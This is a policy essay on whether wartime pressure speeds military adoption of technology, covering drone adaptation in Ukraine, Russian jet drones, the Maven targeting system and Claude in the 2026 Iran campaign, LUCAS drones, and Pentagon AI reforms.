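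A low price alone does not make haste safe, however. The M16 was cheap, and soldiers in combat found its faults quickly, but they had to keep carrying it because they needed a rifle and the Army had bought it in huge numbers. A Ukrainian unit can replace a bad drone with one of hundreds of other products on a marketplace, and when a drone misses, the unit usually loses money rather than its pilot. With body armour, a soldier finds out that a plate is bad only when a bullet goes through it. Software is cheap to replace, but a fault in a program that every headquarters uses can affect all of them at once.

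A factory may be expensive even if its product is cheap. The production lines at Mesquite were not disposable, though each shell from them would have been.

Testing equipment in combat also requires a war, preferably against an enemy like the one the equipment will later face, as the Switchblade's trouble with jamming in Ukraine suggests. A country at peace has to rely on test ranges and people paid to attack its equipment. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its operational testing office of nearly 74 per cent in staff and 80 per cent in budget.

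## Does faster fielding help if the enemy speeds up too?

Both sides learn from combat. While Ukraine was fielding new drones faster, Russia was learning to stop them and building new drones of its own. A new weapon gives its owner an advantage from the day it arrives in useful numbers until the enemy can counter it. The value of fielding it faster therefore depends on how fast the enemy responds.

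### Six weeks against ten, and against four

In a hypothetical example, one side fields a new system every six weeks. If its enemy needs ten weeks to counter each one, the next system arrives four weeks before the last one stops working, so the first side always has at least one that works. If the enemy needs only four weeks, the first side has no working system for two weeks out of every six, so it has an advantage only two-thirds of the time.

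The average number of unanswered systems is the enemy's response time divided by the time between new systems. That is about 1.7 against the ten-week enemy (10/6) and 0.67 against the four-week one (4/6). If the first side doubles its pace and fields a new system every three weeks instead of every six, its average against the four-week enemy rises to 1.3. But if the enemy also halves its response time, to two weeks, the average falls back to 0.67, no higher than before. If the first side had kept its old pace, its average would have fallen to 0.33.

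A weapon's advantage lasts until the enemy fields a counter, so a weapon that took five years to develop can give as long an advantage as one that took five weeks, provided it still suits the war when it arrives. Slow delivery does matter, because it uses up part of the weapon's useful life. The enemy may also start work on a counter before the weapon arrives. If its intelligence service learns of the weapon six weeks ahead, a counter that takes ten weeks to field leaves only four weeks of advantage.

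### Do short advantages add up?

In *Innovation and Adaptation in War* (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that armed forces soon copy or counter any successful method, so the benefit of having it first quickly disappears. He concludes that a force should be wary of large innovations that reduce its flexibility, because it will need that flexibility when the enemy responds. In his view, the forces that adapt well usually have flexible organisations.

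His cases run from the First World War to the Falklands. They include the US Navy's fight against Japanese naval aviation, the US Air Force's response to North Vietnam's air defences, and Japan's response to American submarines. The last two show how much response times can vary. North Vietnam first shot down an American aircraft with a Soviet-made guided missile in July 1965, and by December the Americans had destroyed a missile site with aircraft equipped to hunt its radar. Japan did not set up a general command to escort its convoys until November 1943, almost two years into its war with the United States. American submarines had faulty torpedoes for much of that time, but they eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. An advantage can evidently last for years if the enemy's navy is slow to respond, so the Japanese case is better evidence that flexible organisations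 matter than that advantages vanish quickly.

The Signal, a current-affairs magazine, applied Tattar's argument to Ukraine in June 2025, noting that both sides had drones and knew how to counter them. Drones have still caused 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line zone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, so knowing how to counter them has not been enough to stop them. But Tattar's argument does explain why drones have not given either side a lasting lead.

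Honcharuk agrees that every advantage expires but thinks speed is decisive anyway. He compares a unit that updates its tactics and technology every six weeks with one that does so once a year. While the gap lasts, he says, the faster unit dictates the conditions of every engagement. He would judge any decision a commander, engineer or procurement official makes by how much time it gains before the enemy adapts.

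He also admits that a slower side can compensate with mass, as he says Russia does. In his account, mass determines how long a side can sustain the war, and speed determines how much it gains from the resources it uses. His comparison overstates the advantage of speed, though, because the enemy in it changes only once a year, much more slowly than Russia has.

Much of what Honcharuk recommends is compatible with Tattar's warning. A brigade that changes its drones every six weeks has not made a large, irreversible bet on any of them. The harder case for Honcharuk is an enemy that spends years on a weapon that the faster side's small updates cannot stop. Russia fielded such a weapon in large numbers in the summer of 2026.

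### Jet-powered drones

Russia's main long-range attack drone had been the Geran-2, a cheap propeller-driven version of the Iranian Shahed. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which cost much less than air-defence missiles. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May 2026, and that Russian launches then fell noticeably.

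Russia switched to jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June, 1,500 in July and, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, 2,800 in August. The jets fly at about 400 kilometres an hour, roughly twice as fast as the propeller drones, and most cheap interceptors cannot catch them. *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Ukraine had been stopping more than 90 per cent of the propeller drones but stopped only about 60 per cent of the jets. A jet was therefore about four times as likely to get through.

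Ukraine regained much of its lost ability to intercept jet-powered drones within months. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) puts the interception rate at 50 to 60 per cent in the summer, 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the last full week of November. The October rate matches the one in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and the November rate comes from the General Staff. On 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). He said that even the remaining 20 per cent was "a bloody awful situation".

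His complaint makes more sense alongside the launch figures, which the table combines with these rates. The Armed Forces did not say how many jets Russia launched in October, but their totals and percentages imply about 3,900.

| 2026 | Jets launched per week | Share stopped | Jets not stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 630 | 50–60% | 250–320 |
| October | about 880 | 66% | about 300 |
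| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77.4% | 255 |

Ukraine's defences had improved a great deal, but Russia was launching nearly 80 per cent more jets, so almost as many got through each week in late November as in August. Muchitsch calculates that without the improvement, between 450 and 563 would have got through that week. Ukraine's adaptation roughly halved the damage that the larger attacks could have done, but by launching more, Russia made up for most of its drones' lost effectiveness. Honcharuk describes a similar pattern.

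The interception rates come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in showing progress, and they vary a lot between attacks. Ukraine stopped 84 per cent of the jet drones in a raid reported on 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, but averaged only 66 per cent over the following month. One good week in November is limited evidence. However, the military also published its poor results, and the upward trend is fairly clear.

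It is less clear that fast engineering caused the improvement. Muchitsch gives most of the credit to Ukrainian engineers, manufacturers and soldiers. But Ukraine also uses fighter aircraft against the jets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) stresses the value of foreign munitions for its F-16s. In late October, Harasym and colleagues wrote that manufacturers still needed to refine the new interceptors and start mass production. Much of the early recovery therefore probably came from aircraft and missiles that Ukraine already had or received from its allies.

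Either way, the jets have kept an advantage for about six months. In late November Ukraine was still stopping 91 per cent of the slower drones, well above its rate for jets. *The Military Technological Arms Race in Ukraine*, a podcast from West Point's Modern War Institute, described each innovation in the war as giving a shorter advantage than the last. That may be true of radio frequencies and software, but it is not true of the jets. To stop them cheaply, Ukraine needs a faster class of interceptor, factories to build it and a network to guide it.

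RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* argues that the jets came from years of industrial strategy, although many people saw them as quick adaptation. Ukrainian analysts at the Centre for Defence Reforms saw the change coming in early 2025, more than a year before the surge, but nobody acted on their warnings. Much of Ukraine's effort was going into better interceptors against propeller drones. Ukraine could have shortened the jets' advantage more by starting work in 2025 than by speeding up its updates in 2026.

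The jets are more expensive for Russia than the old drone. President Zelensky said that internal Russian documents showed planned spending for 2027 on jet drones and similar weapons, which Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, puts at $12 billion. However, Meduza (2026), in *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*, expects the defences to be expensive for Ukraine too. Russia is also already using a faster weapon, a small cruise missile called the Banderol. It can reach 600 kilometres an hour, and Russia launches it almost every day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August*.

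### Copying a weapon and stopping it

Tattar's argument covers both imitation and countermeasures, but a countermeasure protects the side that has it, while a copy only lets that side do the same damage in return.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at the front. Ukrainians copied them within a week, but the copies did nothing to stop the Russian ones. In the summer and autumn of 2025, Russian forces used fibre-optic drones, glide bombs and Gerans to cut the supply roads around Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War judges in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that this campaign probably helped Russia advance there. Ukraine now hangs nets to protect important roads, but this is slow and only a very partial solution.

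By the time of the Pokrovsk campaign, Ukraine had fibre-optic drones too, so Russia's early lead cannot fully explain its success. Russia had also created Rubikon, a specialised drone organisation that hunted Ukrainian drone crews and the ground robots that carried supplies. How Russia organised its crews and chose their targets may have mattered more than having the drones first, as Tattar's theory would predict.

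Russia suddenly lost another advantage. In early November 2025 Rubikon began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam. The terminals let pilots steer the drones well beyond their usual range of about 30 kilometres, and by late January they were hitting vehicles on a main road up to 100 kilometres from the front. On 15 January Russia first used the terminals on a longer-range drone, the BM-35. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. By then the Molniya had used Starlink for about three months and the BM-35 for 17 days. Ukraine needed no new weapon to stop them, because a company could switch off the service they depended on. Russia has since looked for substitutes, such as drones that relay signals to one another.

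### Who gained ground in 2026?

The best evidence that Ukraine's speed changed the ground war comes from February 2026, when its forces retook 78 square miles in five days. Horowitz and two other former Pentagon officials, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June, attribute this largely to expanded drone operations. They say Ukraine kept making gains in the spring, after a year of Russian advances. Drones with a range of 30 to 100 kilometres played a large part. They destroyed radars and jammers, which made it easier for other drones to get through, and attacked supply routes, which forced Russia to spread out its forces.

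This account is plausible, but Ukraine's gains began in the same month that Russia lost access to Starlink. Russian troops had reportedly used it for communications and command at the front as well as for drones. Ukraine's counterattacks probably took advantage of this disruption. Within weeks, the Institute for the Study of War found that the loss of Starlink was making Russia less able to hit supplies at long range. Foreign equipment also helped, including the Hornet, a US-supplied drone that costs less than $10,000 to make. Nobody has separated these effects, so we can't say that faster innovation alone reversed Russia's gains.

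The gains were also far from decisive. Horowitz and his co-authors still described the front as fluid, with Russia attacking in the east and around Zaporizhzhia.

Their article appeared before the surge in jet drones. In September Smart and Pfarrer argued that the jets were not winning Russia any territory either. Russia mostly sends its long-range drones against infrastructure and other targets far behind the lines, and a better chance of hitting these targets does not directly help its infantry advance.

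## Has war sped up the military use of AI?

The United States used AI on a larger scale in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier war. However, American forces already had nearly all the tools they used. Their main AI targeting system was almost nine years old, and a new attack drone had reached the Middle East three months earlier. The war was also a limited one for the United States, and Iran could do much less than Russia to jam its enemy's equipment.

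### How Maven reached the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts, who had far more drone video than they could watch. Its computer-vision software looked for objects such as vehicles and people and marked them on the screen. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) treats Maven as an example of fast fielding because it went from training algorithms to live use in under a year.

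The early software was poor, though, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project (interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). Maven's staff tried it in Somalia, partly because a failure there would attract little attention. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Manson says it remained unreliable for years.

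After Google left the project in 2018, the data company Palantir spent about six months building a pilot of what became Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects the target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

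Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then helped to improve Maven. The United States was not fighting, but the war gave it new data and a reason to hurry. The American command in Europe set up a cell to pass intelligence to the Ukrainians. Maven's algorithms had not been trained to recognise tanks or handle snow, so the team collected new satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the software overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

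| Date | Step | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon starts Maven | Limited wars against insurgents |
| 2018 | Google leaves and Palantir takes over | Limited wars against insurgents |
| 2022 | Developers retrain the software for Ukraine | A war in which the US was not fighting |
| 2023–24 | About 20 people using Maven match a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Exercises |
| November 2024 | Palantir announces that it will bring the language model Claude to classified networks | Peacetime contract |
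| February 2026 | American forces use Maven and Claude against Iran | War with Iran |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon makes Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own place in the budget | War with Iran |

Only the last two steps came during the war with Iran, and neither added a new technology. The war did increase use. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Pentagon users were processing 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. But Palantir says the number of Maven users had been doubling every six months for more than two years, so rapid growth began well before the war.

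Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was used in a major war only 15 months after Palantir's announcement, and nearly all of that time was peacetime. A major weapon takes far longer, at eleven or twelve years. Palantir was adding Claude to a program that headquarters already used, so it did not have to persuade each unit to adopt something new. Steckler notes that a central headquarters can adopt such a tool much more easily than the many units below it can change how they fight.

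The war did not end political disputes over military AI either. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A senior Pentagon official conceded that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, but it was responding to the dispute with Anthropic at least as much as to the war.

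### Five thousand targets a day

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military. The official said staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 after Claude was added. The computer-vision software finds the targets in the images, while Claude answers analysts' questions, summarises documents and looks for patterns in what the software has found.

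At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 during the 38-day campaign, nearly 15 times as many as American forces struck. They hit more than 13,000, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The number of aircraft, the supply of munitions and the number of targets worth attacking probably limited the campaign more than processing did.

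In 2025 the United States struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen in 52 days, or a little under 20 a day, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, already had Maven Smart System by then. It later struck about 18 times as many targets a day in Iran, so the increase must mainly reflect a larger force with different orders.

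The exercises of 2023–24 suggest that American forces could already process many targets if they had thousands of staff, and that Maven Smart System let a much smaller team do the work. CSIS instead calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with the American military's statement that the first day's firepower was roughly double that of the first day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it had no such software.

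Speed matters most against targets that move. If a missile launcher drives away after 20 minutes, a process that takes hours will miss it. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut work from hours or even days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision to fire.

However, the more targets there are, the less time people have to check each one. Suppose a cell keeps 20 people on duty around the clock, giving it 480 hours of work a day. They can spend about 29 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than six at 5,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluation. The software has probably improved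 since then, but the paper points out that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether Maven has caught up with the analysts.

### What the strikes achieved

American officials judge the campaign largely by what it destroyed. The 13,000 targets counted by the White House include more than 2,000 connected with command and control. Senior defence officials also said that Iranian drone attacks fell by 83 per cent over the first few days, after strikes on drone factories and other sites. That is a better measure than the number of targets because it reflects what Iran could still do. But it covers only a few days, and Iran may have been saving its drones.

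Steckler thinks the bombing has produced few good results, either strategically or in the fighting. He compares it with Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and still lost. Bateman and Manson also warn against treating a high number of strikes as a sign of success. Manson argues that someone still has to decide what to ask AI, and that faster strikes are little help to a government that has misjudged its enemy's will to fight.

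The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. There is fairly good evidence that AI helped American forces hit more targets with fewer staff. Whether destroying those targets served American aims is a question of strategy, which can't be settled by counting strikes. Rosen found the same problem in the bombing of Germany.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to more than 175, and most of the dead were children. The *New York Times* reported that an American investigation had found the United States responsible.

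The Pentagon opened an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The most detailed later account is *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), published in September by Press TV, which is Iranian state media. It cites officials involved in the inquiry and says the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible. Press TV has an obvious interest in presenting the strike this way.

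Its account broadly matches that of Kane and Chaudhry, who write that the evidence points to old intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. According to several media reports, the school's building had once been part of a military complex. If an outdated record caused the strike, faster processing would not have prevented it. Someone would have had to correct the record, or check it against recent images, before approving the attack.

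### Why LUCAS was quick

The idea for LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, came from war games about China in which the United States ran out of critical munitions within two weeks. A Pentagon team took apart a Shahed recovered from Ukraine and designed its own version, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the theory of adoption capacity, was one of the team's leaders. He said the main obstacle was that the United States was spending nothing on such weapons.

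In 2024 the Pentagon selected the LUCAS drone for its Replicator program, although LUCAS was only a mock-up and competed with more mature systems. SpektreWorks showed the finished drone at the Pentagon in July 2025 and won the contract for it that summer. By late November LUCAS drones were at a base in the Middle East, and in December one took off from a warship. They were first used in combat on 28 February 2026, when the campaign against Iran began.

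LUCAS was fielded quickly mainly because the hardest choices had already been made. The Shahed had proved effective in Ukraine. It is probably a copy of an Israeli weapon, the Harpy, according to defence analysts cited by Reuters in the Deccan Herald. SpektreWorks also makes a target drone that imitates the Shahed for air-defence practice, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* concludes that LUCAS is most likely an armed version of that target.

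The drone also has a narrow purpose and a low price. It costs about $35,000 according to Fortune (2026), while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million. The contract came through a special programme for getting new technology to the forces quickly. Current and former officials also credit the abolition of the Pentagon's requirements process in August 2025, which may have helped with deployment but came after the design was finished.

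The war with Iran led the Pentagon to send more LUCAS drones to the Middle East. The Marine Corps had ordered about 6,000 for a possible war in the Pacific, and the Pentagon diverted the available ones to Central Command. DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* reports that the Pentagon had only dozens of the drones when they were first used in combat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the drone was not yet in full-rate production.

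Scale-up has been slower than the first deployment. From the start of 2026 to early November, the Pentagon sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a reprint of an official announcement. Even if all of them were LUCAS drones, that is about 130 a month, while the plan is for five manufacturers to make 300 a month each, or 1,500 in total. Some production may be going elsewhere, but the gap is large. The Pentagon is still looking for ways to build the drone faster. Altman's *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026) reports that in November a robotics company won a $9 million contract to show that its machines can make LUCAS at remote sites.

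There is little public evidence of how well the drone performed. Iran's air defences were already badly damaged, and an electronic-warfare expert told the *Journal* that there was no meaningful jamming of satellite navigation in the region. China would probably jam satellite navigation heavily.

### A captain who waited

Combat can also make people more cautious about AI. For example, a warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI-based update. Steckler blames the delay on a lack of doctrine and training.

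The Navy could update other software quickly. *Software-Defined Warships* (Sherbinin and Gray, 2025) reports that its ships that year received their first updates by radio link during combat, which improved their Aegis defence systems against Houthi missiles. *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (Defense Daily, 2025) reports that the Navy used a rapid process for learning from engagements 55 times in 15 months, and that the process took roughly 48 hours. Crews had trained on Aegis for years, so the updates changed a system they already understood.

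The captain's decision was reasonable. A commander who installs unfamiliar software during a battle may not be able to tell good advice from bad with only seconds to respond. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although Aegis had worked as designed. Investigators found that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps links the mistake to poor preparation for such conditions.

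Hands-on help can change sceptical users' minds. During Maven's early trouble in Somalia, the analysts gave up on the software, so the project sent someone who knew their work to sit with them and adjust how it displayed its results. They began to use it again, and it later detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen. OSRD's scientists gave radar crews much the same help. Such help takes skilled people and time, which a shorter approval process does not provide.

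### Wartime speed by order

The Pentagon has tried to adopt AI with some of the speed that war brings, but without a major war. Its AI strategy of January 2026, published more than a month before the campaign against Iran, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement on testing, contracts or hiring that is not set by law. The strategy also set a deadline for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June repeated the 30-day rule and ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it can use their technology.

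The military has good reason to hurry. Security approval for a new program can take 12 to 18 months, while AI companies release new models every few months. If a new version appears every three months, a model would be four to six versions out of date by the time the military could use it. In a mid-2026 survey, no Pentagon decision-maker reported an approval time of less than six months. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, say that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago.

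Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has removed checks without building the capacity to replace them. They estimate that the testing office's staff was cut by roughly half in 2025, while Steckler puts the cut at 74 per cent. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The June memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it names no office to ensure this and provides no money. Congress also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

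The critics illustrate the danger with the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries were working largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. The Patriot had been tested for decades and did only one job, whereas a language model does many jobs and changes often.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that skipping tests could slow adoption, because commanders avoid tools they do not trust. The warship captain's decision supports this, but Maven's rapid growth is evidence against it, since its users multiplied even though the last public test showed it was less accurate than people. Staff at a headquarters may accept an imperfect tool if they can check its results, while a captain whose ship is under attack wants more proof.

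The strategy's results so far are mixed. The Pentagon missed its July deadline to show the first results of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had said nothing about their progress. It has done better with hardware. By November 2026, it had spent about $782 million that year on equipment for Central Command, including the attack drones, more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and over 24,000 anti-drone systems. It also plans to open a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

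Replicator delivered only hundreds of systems in two years, so delivering 1,300 attack drones in ten months is an improvement. The Pentagon credits its new way of buying weapons. But all of this equipment went to the command that was at war with Iran, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms helped and how much the war did.

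## Would a crisis shorten the lag in time to matter?

War may speed up the fielding of new equipment, but the slow-integration argument still holds if the equipment would arrive too late to affect the fighting. Cutting the lag from ten years to two makes no difference to a war that ends after five weeks, about as long as the American air campaign against Iran. How far war undermines the argument therefore depends on the kind of emergency, how long it lasts and how much warning a country gets.

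### Crisis, limited war and total war

A tense crisis without fighting mostly helps with money and politics. Britain funded radar because it feared Germany, and it began running its first coastal stations continuously during the Munich crisis, which was possible only because they already existed. Most crises last days or weeks, long enough to switch on what a country has but too short to build much else. A crisis without fighting also produces no combat data, and officers have less reason to give up familiar equipment when they aren't under fire. A long rivalry gives more time but less urgency. The Pentagon started Replicator with China in mind and still fell far short of its target.

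A limited war lowers more barriers, but mainly for the people fighting it. During the Iran campaign, US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo around the world, moved its data scientists from another building to the operations floor. Staff described their problems, and the scientists had 24 hours to produce a first version of a tool. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) cites the command's chief data and AI officer as saying that they made about 33 AI-enabled apps in the first two weeks. One summarised the previous day's flights and cargo in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. These figures come from the manager responsible, and only some of the prototypes are still in use. All the apps ran on Maven Smart System, which Transcom had been among the first to adopt.

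The same war did less to change how the rest of the armed forces are organised. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed a separate command for autonomous warfare only in October, seven months after the campaign began. Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

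A total war would probably remove most political and bureaucratic delay, but not the economic obstacles. Steckler points out that American factory workers earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones, so American drones would still be expensive. Data centres would take years to build even if the government waived the planning rules.

A total war between the United States and China may also be unlikely, because both have nuclear weapons. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. If Fearon is right, the two countries are more likely to face a crisis or a limited war, and neither would shorten the lag as much as a total war would.

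### What would arrive before the end?

The table shows how much time would be left in a war when each item is ready, if work began on the war's first day. The last column shows when each item would be ready if work had begun a year earlier. The times for factories come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. The rest come from Ukraine, the Iran war and the Second World War.

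| Item | Time needed | Left of a five-week war | Left of a six-month war | Left of a four-year war | Ready, with a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool on an existing platform | 1 day–2 weeks | 3–5 weeks | Over 5 months | Nearly all | Before the war |
| Redesigned small drone | 1–2 months | A week at most | 4–5 months | Nearly all | Before the war |
| Trained FPV pilot | 3 months | None | 3 months | 3¾ years | Before the war |
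| New cheap drone, from finished prototype | 4–7 months | None | 2 months at most | About 3½ years | Before the war |
| Converted American car plant | 6–10 months | None | None | Over 3 years | Before the war |
| New factory in China | 6–12 months | None | None | 3 years or more | Before the war |
| F-16s and pilots for Ukraine | 15 months | None | None | 2¾ years | 3 months in |
| New factory in the West | 2 years or more | None | None | 2 years at most | A year in, or later |
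| New fighter (Hellcat) | 26 months | None | None | 22 months | 14 months in |
| New bomber (B-29) | 45 months | None | None | 3 months | 33 months in |

In a five-week war, a country can change its software and perhaps a few drone parts. Otherwise, it has to fight with what it had on the first day. In a six-month war, it could also redesign drones and train pilots, although the new pilots would miss half the war. New factories and aircraft matter only in a war that lasts for years.

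Most of these times end when the first useful items arrive, so they understate how long a new technology takes to matter. Scaling up adds more time, as it did for LUCAS drones and microwave radar. The Hellcat and B-29 were also much simpler than modern aircraft, and nobody knows how much a total war would shorten the development of a major weapon today.

Production depends even more on how long the war lasts. Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year once the country mobilised. At a steady 2.8, output would be only about 10 per cent higher after five weeks and 67 per cent higher after six months, but about 61 times higher after four years. Real growth would probably start more slowly, because new factories add nothing until they open. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber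 production from almost nothing, despite huge government spending.

Small drones are a partial exception. Ukraine first assembled them in workshops rather than in purpose-built factories, so output could rise within months. A country that already had the parts and skilled workers could do the same, but many of the parts come from China.

### What a year's warning is worth

With a year's warning, a country could train pilots, field a new cheap drone and convert a car plant before the war began. China could also finish a new factory in that time, while the United States and Europe probably could not. A year's warning would therefore help China more, at least with production.

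The attacker usually has more warning than the defender because it chooses the date. It can train its crews and stockpile supplies before it attacks, while the defender has to guess whether the preparations are a bluff. Steckler notes that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and he doubts it could count on that much time again.

Governments also waste warnings, as Ukraine largely did with drones between 2014 and 2022. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, because most warnings are uncertain and preparation costs money. With a 10 per cent chance of war, spending $10 billion on preparations useful only in that war is worthwhile if they would prevent more than $100 billion in wartime losses. Preparations that are also useful in peacetime are easier to justify.

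For military AI, these include organising data and networks. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape" for training AI, according to Steckler. The Navy was storing only a tiny share of what its warships' sensors collected. A government can't recover unstored sensor data once a war starts, although it can license a better model within days.

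Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's communications networks, made a similar point in November 2026. He said the armed forces could not move fast enough without a standard architecture, meaning common rules for how their systems fit together. He also stressed training (Harper 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). By then the Pentagon's AI strategy was ten months old and the Iran campaign had ended, but this basic work was still unfinished.

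### Two lessons for an AI race

The faster fielding of technology in wartime supports two opposing conclusions about whether states should race for a lead in AI. One is that peacetime rules limit the military advantage of a lead, and war would lift those limits. The other is that war expands the use of only what a force has already built, tested and trained with, so preparation matters more than having the best model.

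The best case for the latent-advantage view starts with American mobilisation in the 1940s. The size of the American air force in 1939 greatly understated the country's potential air power, which depended more on its factories and engineers. AI could be a larger reserve of the same kind, since software needs no factory. Transcom's experience shows that a headquarters can start using new tools within days of deciding to hurry. A rival that sees the American military using AI slowly in peacetime would therefore have little reason to feel safe.

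In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. If so, even a short lead could matter a great deal.

Steckler makes the best case for preparation, arguing that what American forces can improvise under fire "will matter far less" than what they built, tested and integrated beforehand. The war with Iran fits his argument well, since Maven and the first LUCAS drones were in place before it began. Developers updated Ukraine's Delta system constantly during the war, but Kreps traces its origins to a programme with NATO sponsorship and the defence ministry's backing. Even a high growth rate takes a long time to help a force that starts with nothing.

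On this view, a rival can overcome a small lead in models by using its own models better. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to work. The article adds that China can direct its technology companies to military work at once, while the United States must first pass a law. But this American handicap applies mostly in peacetime, and a total war would probably remove much of it.

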